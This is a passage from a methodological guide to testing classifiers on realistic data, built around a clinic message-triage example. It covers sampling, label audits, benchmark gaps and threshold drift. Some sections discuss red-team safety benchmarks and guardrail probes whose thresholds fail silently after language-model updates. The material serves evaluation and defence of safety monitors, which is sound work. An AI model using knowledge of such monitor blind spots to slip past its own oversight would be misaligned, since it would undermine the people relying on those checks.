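independent ones. For example, if the 400 urgent messages came from 100 patients and $\rho$ was 0.2, they would be worth about 250, and the interval would widen to roughly 64% to 76%. Kaur notes that this is an approximation and prefers a statistical model of the clustering. If the claim covers clinics in general, the clusters are whole clinics, and 20,000 messages from a single clinic provide no information about how much clinics differ.

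The tester also has to count the same thing in the numerator and the denominator. Kaur's example comes from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which produced a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so they would want to know the share of responses that were harmful, but readers cannot calculate it from the published count of prompts.

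A perfect score on a small group is weak evidence too. If 12 of the urgent messages arrived at weekends and the classifier caught all 12, its true detection rate at weekends could still be as low as 78%. Rarer failures need much larger samples to detect. Kaur calculates that a model producing harmful output for 1 in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of producing none in a 520-prompt benchmark. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 independent prompts.

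### Labelling fewer messages

The clinic can reduce the labeling work by using stratified sampling. The tester sorts the messages into groups, labels a larger share of the groups where urgent messages or classification errors are more common, and weights the results to correct for the uneven shares.

Suppose the portal receives 300,000 messages in a month. The tester sorts them into three groups, which are flagged messages, near misses, and everything else. Near misses are messages that the classifier did not flag but that scored just below its threshold or triggered the keyword rule. The nurses label 10,000 messages as follows.

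| Group | Messages in the month | Labelled | Urgent among those labelled | Weight | Estimated urgent in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33,600 | 2,400 | 300 | 14.0 | 4,200 |
| Near misses | 30,000 | 3,600 | 180 | 8.3 | 1,500 |
| The rest | 236,400 | 4,000 | 5 | 59.1 | 296 |
| Total | 300,000 | 10,000 | 485 | | 5,996 |

Each labelled message is weighted by the number of messages it represents, which is the number in its group divided by the number labelled. The classifier flagged an estimated 4,200 of 5,996 urgent messages, a detection rate of 70%, with an interval of about 65% to 75%. Labelling 20,000 random messages would give a slightly narrower interval but take the nurses twice as much work.

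The weights are essential. Without them, the classifier would appear to have caught 300 of 485 urgent messages, or 62%. The last group yielded only five urgent messages from 4,000 labels, but the classifier missed all five, and they represent almost 300. Leaving this group out would raise the weighted estimate to 74%. If the sample had happened to contain ten urgent messages instead of five, the estimate would have fallen to 67%, so the tester should not make this group's sample too small.

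Labelling only the flagged messages is a common shortcut, but it leaves the number of missed urgent messages unknown. The labels show that 12.5% of flags are correct, but the detection rate could be 100%, if no urgent message went unflagged, or 20%, if the classifier missed four for each one it caught. The live test of Swaminathan and colleagues' crisis detector had a milder version of this problem.

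By labelling every message that either the classifier or the keyword rule flagged, the clinic could fairly compare their detection rates. On an average day, it would find that the classifier caught 140 urgent messages and the rule caught 130. Both counts come from the same unknown total of urgent messages, so the classifier's detection rate is 140/130, or about 1.08, times the rule's. The clinic would still not know how many urgent messages both systems missed.

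### When an earlier decision determines who gets a label

Nurses can label any message whose urgency they can judge from its text. But sometimes the true label is an event, such as whether the patient needed hospital treatment within two days. The clinic might know this only for patients whom a nurse called back, and nurses may have mostly called patients whose messages the keyword rule had flagged. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Similarly, a lender learns about repayment only for loans it approved, and Mukundan and colleagues point out that employers mostly observe the performance of people they hired.

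A random sample of the labelled cases still excludes the cases that the earlier decision left unlabelled. If the classifier is also moving to a new site, covariate shift adds further error. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents an estimator that handles both selective labelling and covariate shift. It needs selectively labelled data from the original site (the source) and unlabelled data from the new site (the target).

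In an invented example, 80% of patients at the source hospital are young and 20% are old. Doctors order the test that reveals the true label for half of the young patients but only a tenth of the old ones. A classifier misclassifies 5% of the young and 20% of the old. Its error rate among labelled patients is 5.7%, because few of them are old. Correcting for the doctors' choices gives 8%, the true rate at the source. At the target hospital, 60% of patients are old, so the error rate there will be 14%.

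The corrections work through weights. Let $X$ be a patient's recorded features and $L$ the classifier's loss on that patient (in the example, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise). $D$ is 1 if the label is known and 0 if not, and $\pi_S(X)$ is the chance that the source hospital obtained a label for such a patient. Finally, $c(X)$ is how many times as common such patients are at the target as at the source. The expected loss at the target is then

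$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[c(X)\,\frac{D\,L}{\pi_S(X)}\right].$$

Old patients are three times as common at the target and only one in ten has a label, so an old patient with a known label gets a weight of 3 × 10 = 30. The tester has to estimate these weights, and errors in them can distort the result, so Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict the loss from the recorded features and average its predictions over the target's patients. They use the weighted labelled cases only to correct the model's errors. Small errors in the weights and the model then have little effect on the estimate, because the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors.

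The method relies on four assumptions. Every kind of patient must have some chance of getting a label, and the source site must have enough patients like those at the target site. Apart from chance, the decision to obtain a label must depend only on recorded features, and patients with the same features must have the same distribution of outcomes at both sites. The available data cannot directly confirm the last two assumptions.

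Ulichney and Coston tried the estimator on records from US intensive care units, with one hospital as the source and three with different patient populations as targets. They first simulated the outcomes and the doctors' choices so that they knew the true error. Their estimator had the least bias at all three targets, although at one the results were too uncertain to show which method had the lowest overall error. They then used real laboratory tests that doctors had ordered for some patients and not others. For a blood marker of heart trouble, the uncorrected error was significantly lower than their estimate at two of the three targets. The true error is unknown here because some patients were never tested.

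Simulations also showed that every method, including the new one, became increasingly biased when the assumptions failed, either because an unrecorded factor influenced both the labelling and the outcome or because the relation between features and outcomes changed. At the clinic, a nurse might call a patient back because she remembers his last emergency, which the data do not record. A new definition of urgency would change the relation between features and outcomes. The estimator can give an early warning that a classifier may do badly at a new site, but it cannot replace a labelled sample from that site.

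### Public benchmarks as a substitute

Collecting and labelling real inputs is expensive, so a developer may hope to use a public benchmark instead. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is an influential collection of ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and microscope slides, with shifts between training and test data that occur in practice. In the slide dataset, the classifier must recognise tumours in slides from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that methods that excelled on synthetic tasks still lost considerable performance under natural shifts.

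The clinic can't learn its detection rate from a benchmark like this, since the benchmark contains neither the clinic's patients nor its 2% base rate. But the clinic might still learn which of several classifiers would do best, because Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on the standard test closely predicted accuracy on a shifted set of new photographs, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". If this pattern held everywhere, a developer could pick the most accurate model on familiar data and expect it to be the best after release too.

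The pattern depends partly on which shifts the benchmark contains. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that used chest tubes as a cue for recognising collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images showed these tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that may not hold elsewhere. If tubes are just as common among diagnosed patients at the test hospital, relying on them improves accuracy at both the training and test hospitals, so the test doesn't reveal the fault. The fault would appear only in patients who had not yet been treated, for whom the model would be most useful.

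In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious correlations, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They then audited leading benchmarks, including datasets from WILDS, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. They call those benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and recommend looking for data in which an event such as a pandemic changed the correlations naturally. Their criticism applies only to testing that kind of robustness. A benchmark that fails to expose spurious cues could still predict performance at a site where the same cues hold.

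Even when models with higher standard accuracy also do better on shifted data overall, they can do worse on some groups of inputs within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. They then used optimisation to search for a subset of examples on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. To avoid a result that fitted only the models used in the search, they measured the final correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy on the subset using different models.

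On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between accuracy on standard data and accuracy on shifted data was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 (77%). In a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, a program found a subset of 25,000, about half the total, with a correlation below −0.3. For drawings of everyday objects, the largest such subset had only 250 of 3,929 images, so the share of data affected varies greatly between datasets.

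A program that searches for a reversal might find a meaningless one, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked for this. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method was not just picking out difficult images. The reversal was weaker but still present when the search and the final measurement used different families of models. It did not appear in models trained on images and text and used without further training. The researchers do not take this as proof that these models are robust, because all of the data may have been new to them, or they may have already trained on it.

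Certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in the chest X-ray subset than in the full set. In most of the other datasets, the researchers could not reliably say what the selected examples had in common. A clinic would also need thousands of models to reproduce the method. It can still act on the finding by reporting results for each subgroup it can identify and by not choosing between classifiers on overall accuracy alone.

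Teney, Lin and colleagues found that, on several real datasets, models that performed better on standard test data tended to perform worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later identified one set of conditions that produces this pattern: the training labels contain errors, the model fits those errors perfectly, and the inputs have many features that are irrelevant to the task or only spuriously related to it.

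Their largest experiment used satellite images from the data behind WILDS. They added a spurious correlation between region and label, corrupted each label with 50% probability, and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted every wrong label, those with higher standard accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted images. The relation between the two accuracies was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive among models that trained on noisy labels without fitting all of them.

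A linear classifier shows the mechanism. It adds up weighted features and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. To fit wrong labels, it puts weight on irrelevant features. Suppose it uses $k$ of these, each with a weight of magnitude at least $\tau$, and the shift lowers the total by at least $\gamma$ per unit of that weight on average. The total then falls by at least $\tau\gamma k$ on average. If no positive example has a total above $C$, this average drop exceeds every positive example's total once $\tau\gamma k > C$, and Sanyal and colleagues prove that the probability of an error approaches 1 as $k$ grows further. In their simulations, more training data raised standard accuracy but added more wrong labels to memorise, and accuracy on shifted data fell.

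A 50% noise level is extreme, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often. A buyer can still ask the developer how reliable the training labels were and whether the model was trained until it fitted all of them. If the labels were poor and the model fitted them perfectly, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that the classifier is the best choice.

### How far benchmarks are from real traffic

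To measure how far language model benchmarks are from real use, Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited red-team benchmarks, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur used one similarity measure based on shared words and another based on a neural network's representation of meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, while the average between benchmark prompts and real queries was only about 0.06 on both.

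Some gap is to be expected, because researchers collected the benchmark requests for being harmful, and such requests share subjects that are rare in ordinary chat. Kaur therefore concludes only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic. The result does not measure how far they are from real attacks. A red-team benchmark could still be close to what attackers write, as its designers intend, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

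A measured distance cannot be converted into an error rate. Kaur gives the example of a system that fails on one kind of input, which is almost absent from the benchmark but makes up most of the real traffic. The system can have a perfect benchmark score and fail most of the time in use. To draw any conclusion about real traffic, the tester needs an assumption about how it relates to the benchmark.

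One such assumption is that a benchmark represents each type of request well and only gets their proportions wrong. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, use it to reweight benchmark results, much as the clinic weights its groups of messages. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common that type of request is in WildChat, another collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, did not refuse 2.2% of the benchmark's self-harm requests and 15.2% of its requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries and sexual requests 5.93%. By the paper's formula, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and with a sexual one about once in 110, a difference of around 800 times. (The paper prints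 a smaller figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.)

This corrects the proportions of each type but doesn't account for differences within each type. If real users phrase self-harm requests less directly than the benchmark does, the 2.2% could be far too low. Labelling a small sample of real requests of each type would help test whether the benchmark's requests resemble them.

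### Use without a fixed distribution

A representative test is harder to build for a classifier with no well-defined stream of inputs. A misuse detector for a general chatbot, for example, receives whatever people type. People find new uses for the chatbot after release, and some change their behaviour because of the detector. One might argue that such a system has no deployment distribution, so no test can represent it.

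The objection holds for future traffic, but last month's traffic is a definite set of messages, and a random sample of it supports an ordinary estimate with a confidence interval. Applying that estimate to next month requires assuming that traffic will not change in ways that matter. The tester can partly check this assumption by setting the threshold on data up to March and reporting results for April, May and June separately. Stable results make a stable July more plausible, but they do not rule out a sudden change. Lin and colleagues would have the tester state the period in the claim and collect new evidence before extending it.

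Separate results for each slice can also be used to estimate the detection rate when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose that the clinic's 400 urgent messages include 345 in English, of which the classifier catches 255, and 55 in Spanish, of which it catches 25. Its detection rates are 74% for English, 45% for Spanish and 70% overall. If half of the urgent messages at another clinic were in Spanish, the expected rate would be 60%. Any mix of the two languages would give a rate between 45% and 74%, provided that messages within each language stayed the same. The Spanish rate is uncertain, with an interval of about 32% to 59%. These results can't be used to estimate the rate for messages in other languages, such as Vietnamese.

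For deliberate attacks, the tester can report what happened when people with stated skills, time and access tried to evade the system. Kaur warns against counting every attempt as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in response to the last, has run one trial. A second independent trial needs a new start and a different person or random seed.

A failed attack is better evidence that a system is strong when the attackers break weak systems much more often than strong ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, they break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, so they fail against 10% of weak systems and 90% of strong ones. If they fail against a new system, the odds that it is weak fall by a factor of nine. If they could also break 85% of strong systems, the same failure would lower the odds by only a third. To estimate these rates, the tester needs to run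 the attackers against reference systems whose weaknesses are already known, which few laboratories report doing.

Sampling and attacks will still miss some uses, but the tester can at least list the known gaps. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 included a statement of which risks they did not cover.

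## Checking the failure and finding its cause

A classifier can do poorly on a realistic test because the test is flawed, so the tester should audit the test before anyone repairs or rejects the classifier. The tester should also audit the robustness check, since a classifier can pass it and still be less robust than the result suggests.

### Auditing the realistic test

When positives are rare, a small share of wrong labels can badly distort the measured detection rate. Suppose the clinic's classifier really catches 92% of urgent messages, as it did in the lab, but the nurses mark 1% of the routine messages as urgent by mistake. On a day with 10,000 messages, this adds 98 mislabeled messages to the 200 that are truly urgent. The classifier flags 184 of the 200 and, at its lab false-positive rate of 5%, about 5 of the 98. Its measured detection rate is then 189 out of 298, or 63%, even lower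 than the 70% the clinic found.

But such mistakes would leave the measured false-positive rate at about 5%, and the clinic measured 10%. For label errors alone to cause that rise, about 560 of the messages labelled routine each day would have to be urgent, nearly three times as many as the nurses found.

To check the labels, a senior nurse relabels all 400 urgent messages in the test and 400 random routine ones, without seeing the earlier labels or the classifier's output. If she overturns 8 of the urgent labels, 5 of them on messages the classifier missed, the detection rate rises only from 70% to 71%. If she finds nothing urgent among the routine messages, probably fewer than 1% of all the routine labels in the test are wrong, and almost 6% would have to be wrong to explain the false alarms. She has to review the classifier's successes as well as its errors, because reviewing only the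 errors can only improve its score.

The lab and the clinic can also each label consistently but use different definitions. If the lab counted a message as urgent when it needed a reply the same day, and the clinic's nurses count it as urgent only when it needs a reply within the hour, the two tests measure performance on different tasks. The nurses can check for this by labelling a few hundred lab messages under the clinic's definition and comparing their labels with the lab's.

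Some inputs have no single right label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's standard test images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category. The new labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained models and by 5–6% for language models that accept images. The conventional models had probably learned some of the dataset's mistakes from its training labels. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to how much a score will change, so the tester has to rescore each classifier with the corrected labels.

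Errors in the software that prepares the inputs can also cause a classifier to fail. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. Its accuracy was 6.1 points lower at a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population, than at an academic hospital. One input was the number of times a patient had visited an emergency department, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, they no longer found a significant loss of accuracy due to differences in patients' recorded features.

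The clinic can look for such a fault by running the same 100 messages through the lab's software and the portal's, then comparing the text and the scores. For example, if the portal's export cut off long messages, it would remove a patient's mention of chest pain in the last line.

The tester checks that the sample is representative by comparing it with a month of unlabelled traffic. The two should match in message length, language, time of day and the share of messages the classifier flags, which is 11.2% at the clinic.

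### How much of a drop an audit can remove

Researchers have audited two well-known image tests on which classifiers did surprisingly badly. One is ImageNetV2, a new version of ImageNet's test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could, again using photographs from Flickr (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set.

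With 10,000 new images, sampling error could explain only about 1 point of the drop in accuracy. Another possible cause was overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had reused for years while tuning their models. But each additional point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new set, whereas overfitting should have made gains on the old set carry over less and less. This does not rule out a form of overfitting that adds the same amount to every model's drop.

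The choice of images mattered much more. Crowd workers had selected the candidate photographs that matched a given label. The share of workers who selected an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues assembled three test sets from the same pool, removed the incorrect labels by hand, and compared average accuracy on these sets with accuracy on the original set.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
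|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' selection frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

ImageNetV2 seemed the fairest comparison because its images were matched to the originals, which had an average frequency of 0.71. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers rated each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Many Flickr candidates were poor examples of their label, and some got high frequencies by chance. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, so a middling frequency was more likely to be an underestimate.

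Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing many fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that land heads every time. The chosen coins look rigged, but another ten tosses would show they are fair. When the researchers collected 40 new ratings per image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They then reweighted the ImageNetV2 images to match the originals and corrected for the remaining noise, which left 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop.

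The audit explained about two thirds of the drop by showing that the new test was harder than the old one. That matters to a scientist asking whether the models had overfitted, but it does not make any model more accurate. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know which test is closer to the photographs users will submit. If those photographs are as hard as ImageNetV2's, accuracy on ImageNetV2 is the relevant figure, regardless of why its images are hard.

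Barbu and colleagues created ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in varied positions and rooms. They reported that models' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that many of the photographs showed cluttered scenes, although each had only one correct label. He drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 images and ran six models on the boxed areas alone.

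In Borji's own tests, the models were 20 to 30 points more accurate on the boxes than on the whole images. Their accuracy on the boxes was about 10 to 15 points higher than the results Barbu and colleagues had published. Borji estimates that even if Barbu and colleagues' models had gained 30 points, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. He also noticed some wrong labels and objects that people could hardly recognise, but he did not measure their effect.

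Cropping is a fair correction if the deployed classifier will receive one object at a time, but not if users will submit photographs of whole rooms, because the classifier will then have to handle clutter. Likewise, the clinic could raise its classifier's score by deleting vague messages from the test, but patients would still send them.

### Auditing the pass

Leakage, which happens when information from the test data gets into training, could make the robustness check too easy. If the lab test contains near-copies of training messages, the classifier may recognise them even after a few typos. The developer can search for near-copies, or ask someone who has not seen the training data to write new messages and then alter those. Fomin's malicious-prompt classifier, for example, scored lower on datasets it had not trained on.

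Alterations can also be too mild. Running the check on a system that ought to fail can reveal this. For example, rewording "chest pain" as "my chest hurts" should make the clinic's keyword rule miss the message. If the rule still flags nearly all the messages it flagged before, the rewording has changed too little to test robustness.

Many developers add altered copies of messages to the training data to make a classifier more robust. A later check with the same alterations shows that this training worked, but it is weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of alteration, as Laugros and colleagues found for image corruptions. The developer should therefore keep some kinds of alteration out of training and save them for the check.

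At the clinic, the developer had trained the classifier on text with typos and changed names. Suppose the developer removes the punctuation from the lab messages and replaces some words with similar-sounding ones, as speech-recognition software might, and the flip rate rises from 3% to 19%. The original pass was valid only for the kinds of alterations used in training.

### Separating the possible causes

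If the audit finds that the realistic test is sound, the next step is to find out why the classifier did worse on it. There are four common causes, which need different remedies, and several can be present at once.

| Cause | Typical sign | Data needed | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed base rate | Detection and false-positive rates hold, but the share of flags that are right changes | Labelled real inputs, or unlabelled ones if nothing else has changed | Adjust the threshold and any stated probabilities to the new base rate |
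| Misplaced threshold | Both rates rise or both fall, and AUC holds | Scores with labels; negatives alone are enough for the false-positive rate | Re-set the threshold |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Errors concentrate in kinds of input that were rare in the lab | Inputs from both places, with labels for the unfamiliar kinds | Label more of these inputs and retrain |
| Changed relation between input and label | Errors also rise on familiar inputs | Labels from both places for similar inputs | Relabel and retrain, or add missing information to the input |

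The clinic can test the first explanation without labelling any real messages. If only the base rate had changed, the classifier would keep its lab rates, and the share of messages it flags would be

$$\text{share flagged} = \pi d + (1-\pi) f.$$

Lipton and colleagues use this relation to estimate an unknown base rate $\pi$. With the lab's detection rate $d$ of 92%, its false-positive rate $f$ of 5% and the observed share of 11.2%, the estimate is (0.112 − 0.05)/(0.92 − 0.05), or 7.1%. This is far above the 2% base rate in the nurses' labels because more than the base rate has changed.

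A misplaced threshold cannot fully explain the failure either, because it would have moved the detection and false positive rates in the same direction. At the clinic, detection fell while false positives rose.

### When the threshold is at fault

A study of guardrail probes gives an example of a pure threshold failure. A guardrail probe is a small classifier that flags harmful prompts to a language model. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Updating the model changes its activations, which may change the probe's scores.

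In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the language model with a newer version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

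The share of benign prompts flagged rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, after Mistral-7B, an openly available model, was replaced with its instruction-tuned version. AUC (AUROC in the paper) fell only slightly, from 0.9170 to 0.9112. The detection rate rose from 40% to 79% because harmful prompts also scored higher.

AUC hardly moved because it depends only on how the scores rank harmful prompts against benign ones. Adding the same amount to every score preserves the ranking but pushes more prompts over a fixed threshold. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, cutting detection from 74% to 37%. AUC fell by only 0.004, so someone monitoring AUC alone would have missed both problems.

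To restore the false-positive rate, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. Across the nine comparisons where they tried this, the average rate on other benign prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. They needed no new labels because they already knew the stored prompts were benign.

The repair did not always restore detection. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the detection rate was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair. On a second dataset, it was 71% before the update and 63% after the repair. In the other seven comparisons, the rate after the repair was close to its level before the update or higher.

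Stored benign prompts can also reveal the problem. Shire and Kim counted how many of them crossed the old threshold before and after an update. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly ruled out 89% of the others. A rule based on AUC identified 2% of the cases with such a change. The frequency of these failures is less certain, because one group of nine comparisons had eight failures and the other had three, and the groups differed in both the type of update and the format of the prompts.

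In these experiments the prompts stayed the same and the model changed. The clinic's situation is the reverse, so its stored lab messages would still give a false-positive rate of 5%. It needs recent routine messages to reset its threshold.

The clinic does this by raising the threshold until the classifier flags only 3% of routine messages, the same as the keyword rule. On an average day, both would then raise 294 false alarms, but the classifier would catch 120 urgent messages (60%) and the rule 130 (65%). A better threshold reduces the nurses' workload but doesn't solve the main problem, which is that the scores no longer separate urgent from routine messages well enough.

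### Unfamiliar inputs and changed labels

The clinic's portal collects messages from two channels. Patients type 70% of them into a web form, and the rest are voicemails that software has transcribed. The lab set contained only typed messages. If 2% of the messages in each channel are urgent, an average day looks like this.

| Slice | Messages | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Urgent caught | Urgent missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
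|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | 7,000 | 85% | 5% | 119 | 21 | 343 | 25.8% |
| Voicemail transcripts | 3,000 | 35% | about 22% | 21 | 39 | 637 | 3.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 70% | 10% | 140 | 60 | 980 | 12.5% |

Voicemail makes up 30% of the traffic but accounts for 65% of the missed urgent messages and 65% of the false alarms. The test included 280 urgent messages from the web form and 120 from voicemail. The interval for the detection rate is about 80% to 89% for the web form and 27% to 44% for voicemail, so the difference is too large to be chance.

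The tester should also break down each channel's results by language. If most of the Spanish messages were voicemails, the classifier's poor results on both could have the same cause.

A slice table shows where the errors are, but it does not separate errors caused by unfamiliar inputs from errors caused by a changed relation between inputs and labels. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide a loss of performance between these two causes. They construct a shared distribution from the kinds of input that are reasonably common in both the lab and the clinic, because the two can't be compared on a kind of input that only one of them has.

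Let $P$ be the lab, $Q$ the clinic and $S$ the shared distribution. Let $R_P(x)$ be the average loss on inputs like $x$ in the lab, and $R_Q(x)$ the same at the clinic. The total increase in loss is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar mix}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

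Adding the parts cancels everything except the clinic's loss minus the lab's.

The clinic can apply this method to urgent messages alone, counting each miss as a loss of 1. Leaving out routine messages keeps the change in base rate from distorting the result. The method also works with a coarse description of the inputs, so the clinic sorts its urgent messages into three kinds.

| Kind of urgent message | Share in lab | Share at clinic | Share in shared distribution | Missed in lab | Missed at clinic |
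|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long web message | 60% | 30% | 50% | 4% | 7% |
| Short web message | 40% | 40% | 50% | 14% | 21% |
| Voicemail transcript | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 65% |

If a kind of message has share $p$ in the lab and $q$ at the clinic, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$. This value is 0.2 for both long and short web messages, so each makes up half of the shared distribution. Voicemail gets no weight because the lab had none.

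The miss rate was 8% in the lab and 30% at the clinic. For the shared mix of messages, it would be 9% with the lab's miss rates for each kind of message and 14% with the clinic's. So 1 point of the 22-point increase comes from a harder mix of familiar messages, 5 points from more misses within the familiar kinds, and 16 points from messages that were rare or absent in the lab. The 5-point increase could be because patients word their messages differently from the lab's writers or because the nurses use a different standard of urgency. Relabelling some lab messages would help decide between these explanations.

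With many features, nobody can list the kinds of input by hand, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell which place an input came from. If the two samples are the same size, they weight each lab input by the estimated probability that it came from the clinic, and each clinic input by the estimated probability that it came from the lab. Inputs that could have come from either place therefore count the most. The weighted average losses give the two middle quantities, and the unweighted averages give the lab's and the clinic's actual losses. The method needs labels from both places, but far fewer than training a new model would.

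Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. In one experiment, they left education out of the inputs. A model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Using the method, they attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia's data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

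Other experiments distorted the mix of ages in the training data. When the data contained nobody over 25, the method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar inputs, and collecting data from all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented, the method attributed more of the drop to familiar but harder inputs becoming more common. Giving more weight to the older people already in the data was then enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

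These tests were favourable because the researchers knew what they had changed. They also caution that the line between a harder mix of familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs is partly arbitrary. At the clinic, voicemail is clearly an unfamiliar input, because the lab set had none.

### Searching for the affected inputs

The clinic was lucky that its messages recorded their channel. Testers who don't know which slices to check can search for them with SHIFT, a method from Singh and colleagues. It looks for a subgroup with a large loss and then for the variables that explain the loss.

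1. The user decides in advance how small a subgroup and how small a loss to ignore. For the clinic, these might be 5% of messages and 5 percentage points.
2. The user divides the labelled data from both places into two parts. With one part, the program trains models to predict the classifier's errors in each place, and uses them to propose subgroups in which the errors have increased.
3. With the other part, the program tests whether the increase exceeds the chosen limit. It runs separate tests for a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.
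4. If a test finds a large loss, the program considers one variable, or group of variables, at a time and tests whether a shift in those variables alone would explain the loss. It keeps every explanation that the data do not reject.
5. A person investigates the remaining explanations.

The search and the test need separate data because a program that examines enough subgroups will find one that looks bad by chance. A small dataset can reject few explanations, so the list of those that survive may be long, and being on it is weak evidence. SHIFT also missed real problems in simulations. With 8,000 cases from each place, it detected a harmful change in the inputs 94% of the time but a harmful change in the relation only 56% of the time.

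Singh and colleagues used the method to find the faulty count of emergency visits. The count came up as a possible explanation for both kinds of change, which can happen when a variable is defined differently in two places.

They also studied a model that predicts who has public health insurance. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 points when they moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana. SHIFT identified a subgroup of about half the people in Louisiana for whom accuracy had fallen by 19.4 points, and flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation. Retraining the model for everyone raised AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, while updating it only for the affected subgroup and variables raised it to 0.75. The intervals for the two results overlap, so this one case does not show that targeted updates are better.

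Singh and colleagues designed SHIFT mainly for data in tables. The clinic could use it on recorded features such as a message's length, language and time of arrival, but it could identify wording as an explanation only if someone first described that wording with suitable variables.

### Equal in the lab, different in use

Sometimes the developer could have trained a better classifier from the same data but had no way to recognise it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. They retrained models with small changes, such as a new random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting values for training, and found that models with nearly the same accuracy on the standard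 test could differ much more on other tests. For example, models that detect eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

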